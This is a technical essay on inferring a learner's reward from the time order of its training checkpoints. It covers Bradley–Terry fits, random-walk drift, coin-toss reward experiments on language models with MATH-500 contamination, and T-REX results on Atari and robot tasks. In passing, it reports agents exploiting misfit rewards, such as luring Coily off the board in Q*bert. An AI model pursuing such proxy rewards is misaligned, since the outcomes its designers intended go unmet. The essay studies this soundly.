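The task is a bandit, with a single state and three actions, of which only the first earns a reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action, and another always takes the third. Two more take the first action with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise take the second. The data consist of three comparisons, in which each of the other three demonstrators beats the one who always takes the third action. All three comparisons are correct under the true reward, (1, 0, 0).

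The best fit is nevertheless (0, 1, 0), with a Bradley–Terry loss of 1.33, against 1.69 for the true reward. Putting the single point of reward on the second action widens the gap in two comparisons, while putting it on the first substantially widens the gap in only one. An agent trained on the fitted reward would always take the second action and earn no true reward. The fitted reward also gives the perfect demonstrator and the worst one the same score, zero.

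This result depends on the normalisation and on which comparisons are missing. If the rewards may take any value, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1, −2), which ties the first two actions instead of preferring the wrong one. If the four demonstrators were successive checkpoints of one learner, ending with the perfect one, the time labels would also rank the perfect demonstrator above the two that mostly take the second action. With those comparisons included, the normalised fit returns (1, 0, 0). The counterexample shows that correct labels don't guarantee a correct fit, but it applies to incomplete sets of comparisons, not to every time order.

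### With unlimited data, the score is a density ratio

More recordings eventually remove most of the arbitrariness described so far, provided that the checkpoints overlap in behaviour. A poor early checkpoint will occasionally produce a run that looks like a late one, and a late checkpoint will sometimes fail as an early one did. Once the same behaviour appears on both the earlier and later sides of the comparison, no reward can order every pair correctly, and the best fit becomes finite.

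Suppose there are two checkpoints, and let $p_1(\tau)$ and $p_2(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the earlier and the later one produce trajectory $\tau$. The observer repeatedly draws one recording from each and labels the later one as better. Two particular trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, can meet in two ways. With probability $p_2(\tau)\,p_1(\tau')$, $\tau$ comes from the later checkpoint and wins. With probability $p_2(\tau')\,p_1(\tau)$, it comes from the earlier one and loses. Its share of wins in these meetings is

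$$\frac{p_2(\tau)\,p_1(\tau')}{p_2(\tau)\,p_1(\tau') + p_2(\tau')\,p_1(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\tau)-\ell(\tau'))}}, \qquad \ell(\tau) = \log\frac{p_2(\tau)}{p_1(\tau)}.$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\ell$ as the score. More generally, whenever winners and losers come independently from two distributions, the Bradley–Terry model describes the comparisons exactly, and the score is the logarithm of the density ratio, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, the fit recovers this score up to an added constant.

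The density ratio has a simple form when a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability under checkpoint $k$ is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each step by the probability $\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$ that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. If the environment is the same at both checkpoints, everything except the policy cancels:

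$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_2(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This is a return whose reward at each step is the logarithm of the factor by which the action's probability in that state has changed. The true reward and the physics of the task affect the formula only through their effect on how the policy changed.

The average score of trajectories from the later checkpoint is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how different they are and is never negative. The average score of trajectories from the earlier checkpoint is never positive, so the fitted reward rates the later policy at least as highly as the earlier one, even if the true return fell.

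The result applies quite directly to the toxicity audit by Bou and colleagues, which compared a language model with its trained copy. With enough answers and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted reward for an answer would be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained copy to its probability under the original. Anyone with both models can calculate this without fitting a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues point out that this reward resembles the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, a method for tuning language models on preferences without a separate reward model.

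T-REX fits this account less closely because its network takes in states but not actions. In general, a reward that depends only on the current state cannot equal the log ratio of two action probabilities. T-REX also compares stretches cut from the middle of runs. Both the actions in a stretch and its starting state give evidence about which checkpoint it came from. For stretches of a single state, the fitted score is the logarithm of how many times more often the later checkpoint visits that state than the earlier one does. So any state that early runs seldom reached gets a high score, whether or not reaching it was the goal.

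### A preference made by sharpening

Fitting can produce a reward in this way even when the learner had no true one. For example, a policy for a bandit with three actions, none of which ever earns anything, might take them with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at the first checkpoint and (0.105, 0.237, 0.658) at the second. Halving the temperature, a setting that controls how random a policy is, produces this change because it squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Engineers often reduce randomness on a fixed schedule during training.

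The fitted scores are the logarithms of the three ratios.

| Action | Earlier probability | Later probability | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.105 | −0.64 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.237 | −0.24 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.27 |

The third action wins 71% of its comparisons with the first, and an agent trained on these scores would always take the third action. The true reward is zero for all three actions, so the preference between them comes entirely from sharpening. The score is the logarithm of the original probability plus a constant, so the fit has recovered how often the learner initially chose each action. More data would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

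Sharpening can be mistaken for learning because both make some actions more common. The ratio can also understate the value of something the learner had mastered before the first recording. Suppose the first of three actions is the right one, and the probabilities go from (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) to (0.99, 0.006, 0.004). The learner has improved, but the fitted scores are 0.01, −1.15 and 1.39, so an agent trained on them would always take the third action, which the learner almost never takes. Someone who ignored the order and looked only at the final policy would have picked the right action.

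For the walking robot, the fitted reward therefore depends on which checkpoint comes first. If the robot had already stopped falling over by then, the probabilities of the actions that keep it upright would barely change afterwards. The fitted reward would then give almost nothing for balance, however much the engineers' reward depended on it.

### How far apart should the checkpoints be?

The density ratio is finite only for behaviour that both checkpoints can produce. For any other behaviour, the choice of reward again depends on margins, units and algorithms.

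Long trajectories cause the same problem well before the overlap disappears. In the sharpening example, a single action from the later policy has an average log ratio of only 0.057, so it is weak evidence of when it was taken. If each recording contains 200 such actions, the average total is 11.4, so a typical late recording is about 90,000 times more probable under the later policy than under the earlier one. A modest sample of recordings could then look perfectly separable. T-REX cuts recordings into short stretches, which restores some overlap as well as producing more training pairs.

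Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that help a fit when comparisons are limited. The first is large gaps between the scores, which a small error cannot reverse. The second is connectivity, which is roughly how well the comparisons link different outcomes. In synthetic tests with 16 possible items, they varied how losers were drawn, from very easy ones to very hard ones. Both extremes gave low connectivity, which went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

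For time labels, this suggests that checkpoints can be too close together or too far apart. Close checkpoints differ only slightly, so the differences take a lot of data to measure, while distant ones share too little behaviour. Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with the score used to simulate the data, which for time labels is the density ratio. Better spacing therefore helps an observer measure how the learner changed, but doesn't make that change a better guide to the reward.

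### Pooling many checkpoints

An observer usually has more than two checkpoints and pools the comparisons between them. The exact result then tends to fail because winners and losers are no longer independent. With three checkpoints, a loser from checkpoint 2 can only have been paired with a winner from checkpoint 3, so if the losing trajectory is typical of checkpoint 2, the winner is more likely to be typical of checkpoint 3.

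Suppose the robot can fall, crawl or walk. It falls in 80% of runs at the first checkpoint, crawls in 80% at the second and walks in 80% at the third. At each checkpoint, the other two outcomes occur in 10% of runs each. If every pair of checkpoints supplies the same number of comparisons, crawling beats falling by 7.3 to 1, and walking beats crawling by 7.3 to 1. Odds multiply in a Bradley–Terry model, so walking should beat falling by 53 to 1. The pooled odds are only 27 to 1, so no set of scores can reproduce all three odds.

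Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair of outcomes weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Minimising the loss therefore finds the set of probabilities closest to the true ones that some scores can produce, which is called a projection. For the robot, this compromise is mild and preserves the order, giving odds of about 6.5 to 1 for each of the two smaller steps and 42 to 1 for walking over falling.

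However, the pooled odds depend on when the engineers saved their checkpoints. For example, a learner might take a shortcut in 20% of runs at checkpoint 1, 60% at checkpoint 2 and 30% at checkpoint 3, and otherwise take a longer route. With these three checkpoints, the shortcut wins 57% of its comparisons with the longer route, so it gets the higher score. If the engineers then save two more checkpoints while the policy stays the same, the shortcut's win rate falls to 48%, and the longer route gets the higher score.

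An observer can make winners and losers independent by splitting the checkpoints into an early group and a late group, then drawing every loser from the early group and every winner from the late one. Pukdee and colleagues note that people who control the data collection can often enforce independence in this way. The score is then the log density ratio between the two groups, which has a clear meaning. But the probability of a trajectory under a mixture of policies isn't generally a product of one factor per step, so the ratio no longer splits into a reward for each action. The ratio also still depends on how many checkpoints of each kind went into the groups.

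### Why human comparisons can do better

Skalse and colleagues showed that the same Bradley–Terry fit can recover the true reward when people supply the labels and their error rates follow the gaps in true return. That result allowed people to compare any two stretches of behaviour. If they see only complete runs from the starting states, unlimited comparisons still determine the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. Neither affects which policies are optimal in that environment. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results rely "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data.

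With time labels, how often the same behaviour wins or loses depends instead on how much the checkpoints overlap. As with human labels, the log odds of a win are a difference of two scores, but each score is now a log density ratio rather than a true return. The method that recovers a reward from noisy human judgments therefore recovers the change in the policy from time labels. This change agrees with the true return only if the learner makes trajectories more probable in step with their true returns, which only some learning rules do.

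The difference is clearest in the size of the fitted gaps. With time labels, the observer can change the gaps just by waiting longer before the second recording. Suppose the zero-reward bandit keeps sharpening until its probabilities are proportional to the fourth power of the original ones instead of the square. Every gap between the fitted scores then triples, although all three actions still earn nothing.

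## Can a learner with no goal, or a random reward, pass the same test?

Even if a learner was only drifting, some reward will often rank its checkpoints in exactly the order they occurred, and with enough features some reward certainly will. Some language models rewarded by coin toss became much better at mathematics, so an observer would have had good reason to conclude that they were rewarded for correctness.

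### The odds for aimless drift

Suppose an observer has 12 checkpoints and averages $d$ features, such as upright steps and low-effort steps, over the recordings from each one. A linear reward is any weighted sum of these features. Twelve checkpoints make 66 pairs, but a reward that orders the 11 neighbouring pairs correctly also orders the other 55 correctly, as in the example with four checkpoints.

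Now suppose the learner has no goal and its averages simply wander. Each of the 11 steps between neighbouring checkpoints is independent of the others, and is as likely to go in any direction as in the opposite one. James Wendel proved a theorem in 1962 that gives the probability that some linear reward rises at every step. For $N$ steps in $d$ features it is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

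The steps can be any size, but they must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two steps along exactly the same line.

The two-feature case shows where the formula comes from. Each step defines a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights. Rewards on one side of the line rise at that step, and rewards on the other side fall. Eleven lines cut the plane into 22 wedges, and all the rewards in a wedge rise and fall at the same steps. Reversing a step swaps the two sides of its line. There are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ ways to choose which steps to reverse, all equally likely, and in exactly 22 of them the rewards in some wedge rise at every step. The probability is therefore 22/2,048, or about 0.01. With more features, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the sum in the formula counts the regions between them.

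| Number of features | Probability that some linear reward orders all 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.95 |
| 11 or more | 1 |

The probability of a perfect fit is exactly one half when there are twice as many steps as features. An observer who treated the 66 pairs of checkpoints as independent tests would take a perfect fit as much stronger evidence than it is. With five features, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 50 trillion for 66 independent steps, but the true probability for 12 checkpoints is 38%.

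Practical reward models have many more than five features. Even if training could adjust only the weights on the 256 outputs of a T-REX network's last hidden layer, the model would have a 50% chance of perfectly fitting 512 steps of aimless drift, and the T-REX experiments have only about 100 checkpoints. These odds apply to checkpoint averages. Single recordings are noisier, and there may be no reward that orders them all.

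Using few features helps only if the observer chooses them in advance. A single wandering statistic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of rising at every step or falling at every step. But an observer who looks through 1,000 independent statistics has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does.

These odds depend on the learner's drift accumulating from one checkpoint to the next. If the learner never changed, and its averages differed only through measurement error, a single statistic would have only about a 1 in 240 million chance of rising throughout or falling throughout. This is because a checkpoint that scores high by luck is usually followed by a lower one. So a perfect order in a statistic chosen beforehand is strong evidence that the learner changed, but much weaker evidence that a reward caused the change.

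### Testing on held-out pairs

The usual check for a chance fit is to hold out some pairs, fit the reward to the rest, and see whether it orders the held-out pairs correctly. This adds little if the observer picks the held-out pairs at random from the 66, because the order of most of them follows from pairs still in the training set. For example, if the return rises from checkpoint 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, it must rise from 3 to 7. Fresh recordings from the same checkpoints don't add much either, because they can show that the observer measured the averages accurately, but not why the averages differ.

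Aimless drift can also pass the seemingly stricter test of holding out whole checkpoints from the middle of the run. When a learner wanders through far more features than it takes steps, and no small group of features dominates, its steps are almost at right angles to one another. If the observer uses the total change from the first checkpoint to the last as the reward weights, those weights are the sum of all the steps. The return then rises along each step by roughly that step's squared length, because the other steps contribute almost nothing. The sum includes the steps into and out of any held-out checkpoint, so the reward ranks that checkpoint correctly too.

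Later checkpoints are a better test. If the observer fits a reward to the first eight checkpoints and the learner is only wandering, the return under that reward is as likely to fall as to rise at each later checkpoint. The chance that it rises at all four remaining checkpoints is 1 in 16. However, a steady trend in something irrelevant, such as the robot's low-effort steps, will probably continue, and the learner will then pass the test.

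### How straight is a training path?

Even a random walk has a direction in which it appears to make steady progress. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied walks with many steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They proved that component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variation, so the first component alone accounts for about 61%.

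The walk's position along component $k$ follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, where $t$ is the current step and $n$ is the total number of steps. The first component traces half a cosine wave, moving from one extreme to the other without turning back. It looks like a smooth trend over time, even though each step was random. The second component turns back halfway. These curves do not depend on the distribution of the random steps, provided that the steps average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the theory closely.

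Even a pull towards the starting point may not bring the walk back. If each step also shrinks the distance from the start by a fraction $\alpha$, then for about the first $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps (about 500 when $\alpha$ is 0.001) the walk behaves as though there were no pull. It then wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the start and, in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, never comes back.

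Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these walks with the path of the weights of a real image classifier, ResNet-50, over 150,000 training steps. Most components of the path looked like those of a random walk, but the first accounted for even more of the variation than in a random walk, especially towards the end of training. They describe the path as a random walk with a large drift. They measured weights, but a reward model receives only behaviour, and a smooth change in weights can produce an uneven change in behaviour. Still, if a reward model has many features that respond smoothly to the weights, those features would show similar trends.

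Drift reduces the number of independent constraints the checkpoints provide. In Wendel's setting, the 11 steps point in unrelated directions, so each can rule out different rewards, but they cannot rule out every reward if there are 11 or more features. When the steps share a strong common direction, any reward that rises clearly along it will probably rise at every step. If a statistic rises by an average of two standard deviations per step, with independent, normally distributed variation, it will rise at all 11 steps with probability 0.78, compared with 1 in 2,048 without drift. If the path is straight, an observer learns no more about the direction of the reward from all 12 checkpoints than from the first and last.

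### Rewarding answers by coin toss

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can choose a reward that has no connection with behaviour. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this reward with several others, including one set by a coin toss.

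The experiment started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and each answer had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16. It raised the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with above-average rewards and lowered it for those in answers with below-average rewards.

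Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows how much it gained over 300 training steps with each kind of reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
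| Putting any answer in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

The bias of the coin mainly affected how fast scores rose. Coins that gave a reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points. A coin that never gave a reward changed nothing, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group.

The effect did not carry over to most other models. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI generally gained little from random rewards or got worse. The results also depended on the test. The 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, were newer than the training data of all the models. On these questions, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

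Shao and colleagues also tracked how often the model wrote Python code in its MATH-500 answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Under the random rewards of the coin-toss run, the share with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. Under correct rewards, it rose sharply, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

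To find out whether the habit caused any of the improvement, they made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models, which did not reason well in code.

### Why did it help?

Rewards assigned by coin toss should, on average, not push the model in any direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a theory that makes this precise. The useful signal in a reward is proportional to $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that get a reward and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that do not. With a fair coin, both shares are one half, so $J$ is zero and the theory predicts drift without learning. Experiments on writing code agreed with this prediction. Researchers have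 offered three main explanations for the mathematics results, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

One explanation is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of answers. Once these updates have moved a token's probability more than 20% above or below its starting value, clipping blocks further movement in that direction but still allows movement back. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its rise. As a result, the updates from random rewards no longer cancel out, and on balance they favour whatever the model already tended to write.

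Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off in several ways. Without clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, though some runs improved by chance. They called the mechanism a conjecture in June 2025 but presented clipping bias as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and disagree. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping made the model's answers more predictable and turning it off made them more varied, but accuracy could improve either way. They also saw gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training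 became unstable.

Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose $n$ of the 16 answers in a group are correct. Under a perfect checker, the correct answers' rewards would exceed the group average by a total of $n(16-n)/16$. Assigning rewards by coin toss removes this advantage on average, a loss of 4 points when 8 answers are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why strong models have steadier runs. It doesn't explain why they improve, because random rewards don't favor correct answers on average, however many there are.

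Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after the Qwen model was released, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

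Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but runs with random rewards were unstable and produced no reliable gain. Their explanation also relies on clipping, which they think strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them high probability.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As a Qwen model trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of problems and answers. Llama and OLMo models did not show this split. Yan and colleagues also found that scaling some neurons in the Qwen model's middle layers up or down could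 strengthen or weaken its performance on contaminated questions. These results are good evidence that the model was retrieving memorised answers, though they measured perplexity in the wrong-answer runs, not the coin-toss runs.

Some of the improvement may only reflect a poor starting prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

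Memory cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, before any reinforcement learning, and trained each copy with correct rewards and with random ones. They obtained gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, which they attribute to what the starting model can almost do.

| Stage of OLMo-2's original training | Mean gain with correct rewards | Mean gain with random rewards |
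|---|---|---|
| Early, after 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Late, after 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into a further stage with more task-focused data | Not compared here | 26.8 points |

The runs behind the last figure differed widely. The copy started at 13.5% accuracy, and four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Later copies did not keep the ability. Across 12 copies from this further stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with a mean gain above 10 points in only three copies.

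In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of the late stage and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. When the newer copy wrote the answers, the older copy gained 2.9 points on average and the newer one gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models themselves, since they learned from identical answers and rewards.

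Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with meaningless random tokens. One copy of the model began at 20.5% accuracy, and when the prompts still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of its 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, so the model probably improved by more reliably using a way of answering that it already knew. They accept that it may have learned a better way of producing answers rather than any new mathematics.

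These explanations can all be partly right. A model may have memorised answers, code and a suitable answer format before reinforcement learning begins, and random updates can make any of these more common. The evidence for memorisation is strong for Qwen on MATH-500, but Mao's results show that memorisation isn't necessary elsewhere. The role of clipping is the least settled, because the two groups that switched it off reached different conclusions.

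### What would an observer name as the reward?

Suppose an observer receives answers from the start and end of the coin-toss run, labels the later answers as better, and fits a reward that depends only on whether an answer is correct. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to about 70.8% in this run, so when a correct answer from one checkpoint is paired with a wrong answer from the other, the correct answer is the later one 71% of the time. In the run with correct rewards, accuracy rose to about 78.5%, and the same calculation gives 79%. The observer would conclude in both cases that the model was rewarded for being correct. The fitted preference is somewhat weaker in the coin-toss run, but a shorter run with correct rewards could have produced a preference of the same strength.

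Python use would track the time order of the coin-toss run even more closely. If the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 95.6%, the answer with code would be the later one in 92% of comparisons between an answer with code and one without. An observer who considered both correctness and code might conclude that the reward was for code, or for correct answers written in code, and would still be wrong.

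When the true reward is a coin toss, its expected return is the same under every policy, so it ranks all the checkpoints equal and lies outside the feasible set. Any reward that fits the order is therefore one the engineers did not use. The run on wrong answers would mislead the observer further, because the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points even though training rewarded only particular wrong answers.

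Mao and colleagues prove that no analysis of coin-toss runs, however much data it uses, can reveal which answers the engineers considered correct. The theorem assumes that the rewards are independent coin tosses and that nothing else in the training depends on a checker. Under those assumptions, replacing a checker that accepts correct answers with one that accepts wrong answers leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The proof gives both versions the same random draws and shows that they then produce the same answers, rewards and updates at every step.

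When a model improves at mathematics, correctness is a sensible guess at its reward, because hardly anyone trains a model on random rewards. But that guess rests on what the observer knows about engineers. The time labels would favour correctness whether the reward was correctness or random, so a run on random rewards makes a useful control.

The risk also depends on what the learner could do at the start. The OLMo-2 copy with little training gained only half a point from random rewards, and a robot that can't walk at the start is unlikely to learn to walk from them, though its later recordings may still show steady drift in other features. Language models are harder to audit because they usually start with many abilities that almost any further training might bring out.

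## How well has the method worked, and which trends has it mistaken for the reward?

Brown and colleagues tried time labels on eight sets of recordings from simulated running tasks. In seven, the agent trained on the fitted reward travelled further than the learner had in its best recording. But they used their knowledge of the true reward in several places, which an auditor could not do. Experiments with preference labels and with language models have since found many trends that could be mistaken for the reward.

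### The running tasks

The tasks were HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Brown and colleagues used overlapping sets of poor recordings, which they call stages. They fitted rewards to each stage twice, once with the recordings ranked by true return and once by date. The table gives the distance covered. Each figure for a fitted reward is an average over 25 runs, five from each of five trained agents.

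| Recordings | Best recording | Fitted to true ranking | Fitted to time order | PPO trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Stage 1 (worst 9) | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah Stage 2 (worst 12) | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah Stage 3 (worst 24) | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper Stage 1 (worst 9) | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
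| Hopper Stage 2 (worst 12) | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 15.94 |
| Hopper Stage 3 (worst 18) | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant Stage 1 (worst 12) | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
| Ant Stage 2 (worst 40) | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

Time order did better than the true ranking in four rows and worse in the other four. Its best result, 154.67 in HalfCheetah Stage 3, is 72% further than the best recording and 78% of what PPO reached with the true reward. The runs behind that result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 57.43 against 3.84 with the true ranking, so some must have fallen far short of the average.

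On Ant Stage 2, the new agent covered 1.28, while the learner had covered 54.64 and a method that copied the best recording reached 26.56. Wrong time labels cannot be the main cause of the new agent's failure, because an agent trained with the true ranking covered only 7.34. Brown and colleagues found that the fitted return tracked the true return less closely in Ant than in the other two tasks. In their table, GAIL, another imitation method, beat the time-ordered agent on Hopper Stage 3 by 12.63 to 11.17, although they write that the time-ordered agents beat GAIL and the copying method everywhere except Ant Stage 2.

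They do not report how often the time labels agreed with the true returns. In a separate test on Hopper Stage 1, they randomly swapped neighbours in the true ranking, and performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. An occasional setback in the learner's progress would therefore do little harm. But a steady trend, unlike random swaps, favours a particular wrong reward.

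The HalfCheetah results also suggest that the fitted reward captured more than speed. The learner crawled first and only later tried to run upright. Agents trained on rewards from Stage 1 crawled faster than the learner, but the fitted reward was apparently not good enough to make them abandon that gait. If it had measured only forward speed, they should have come close to a distance of 199.11, as PPO did on the true reward, but they covered about a quarter of that.

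### What the experimenters supplied

Picking out the nine worst recordings requires knowing the true reward, which an observer may not. If a robot improves at nearly every checkpoint, its nine worst recordings are roughly its first nine, made while its speed was rising quickly. The selection then excludes later recordings, in which its speed may have levelled off while its gait kept getting smoother. Pairs of those recordings would be evidence for smoothness rather than speed as the reward, so excluding them weakens the case for rival rewards like smoothness. The selection could also introduce errors, because a late run that ended in a fall would be among the worst, but its time label would rank it near the top.

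The Atari racing game Enduro offers a clearer case, although Brown and colleagues ranked its recordings by true score rather than by time. PPO scored nothing in Enduro for the first 3,000 training updates, so they used recordings only from update 3,100 onwards. Ranking recordings from those first 3,000 updates by time would have marked every change in the learner's driving as an improvement, even though its score stayed at zero. Starting late rules out any reward that fits only these early changes, but the experimenters had to see the score to know when to start.

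The torque penalty in the running tasks was also outside knowledge, since it is part of the true reward. It makes some wrong rewards less harmful. Fast running involves fast joints, so a network might reward joint speed instead of forward speed. An agent trained on joint speed alone could thrash in place, but the penalty reduces its total reward for doing so. Brown and colleagues report no test of the fitted reward without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the results depended on it.

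The Atari games all used true or human rankings, and the network could also have mistaken parts of their on-screen displays for the reward if these had not been masked. Brown and colleagues worried that it might just count the digits in the score. A reward based on the number of digits would be the same at 100 points as at 900, and the agent would collect it at every step it stayed in the game with a three-digit score. Hiding the lives counter removes a reward for having lives left. They also hid the sector number and the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider, and the power level and inventory in Hero. Choosing what to hide required knowing each game well enough to decide which displays would mislead the network.

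### High scores from a poor reward

In the Atari results, an agent's score is only loosely related to the quality of the fitted reward. The table compares the score of the learner's best recording with the scores of agents trained on rewards fitted to true rankings and to rankings by paid online workers. The last column gives the share of the workers' majority votes that agreed with the true scores.

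| Game | Best recording | True rankings | Human rankings | Human labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
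| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

Label accuracy is a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Agents did well on Beam Rider, where 63.0% of the labels were correct, but badly on Pong, where 79.6% were. The agents' scores slightly overstate how well the method works, because each comes from the best of three training runs, and identifying the best run requires seeing the true score.

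On Q\*bert, the fitted reward tracked the true return poorly, but the agent scored about 40 times as much as the best recording. Brown and colleagues found that it had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which the learner had never done in the recordings. Whatever the network had learned to reward happened to lead the agent to a trick that scores points in the game.

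In Pong, the fitted reward favoured long, close games, probably because a long game is a sign of skill among losing players. As such a player improves, it returns more balls and takes longer to lose. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the learner lost every recorded game, by 6 points at best and by 15.6 on average. The new agent lost by 2 points on average, which is better than any recorded game, but a decisive win would have ended the game sooner and stopped the predicted rewards. An agent from earlier work, which had thousands of preference labels collected during its training, won by 19 points on average.

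These labels were correct, but labels based on time order would show the same trend for the same learner as long as the learner kept taking longer to lose.

A good policy can also come from the training method instead of the reward. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely from stored recordings, using an algorithm that both imitates the recorded actions and pursues reward. On expert recordings of Hopper, a constant reward gave a normalised score of 95.1, against 110.2 for the true reward. In a 3D video game, the constant reward scored 33.1 and the true reward 34.4. The constant reward did far worse on most other datasets, so the reward usually mattered. On a mediocre Hopper dataset, though, a T-REX reward fitted to true rankings gave 80.3 and the true reward 59.3. An agent's performance therefore does not measure how close the fitted reward is to the true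 one. Brown's agents did not imitate anything, so their successes are somewhat stronger evidence for their fitted rewards.

### Correct labels, wrong reward

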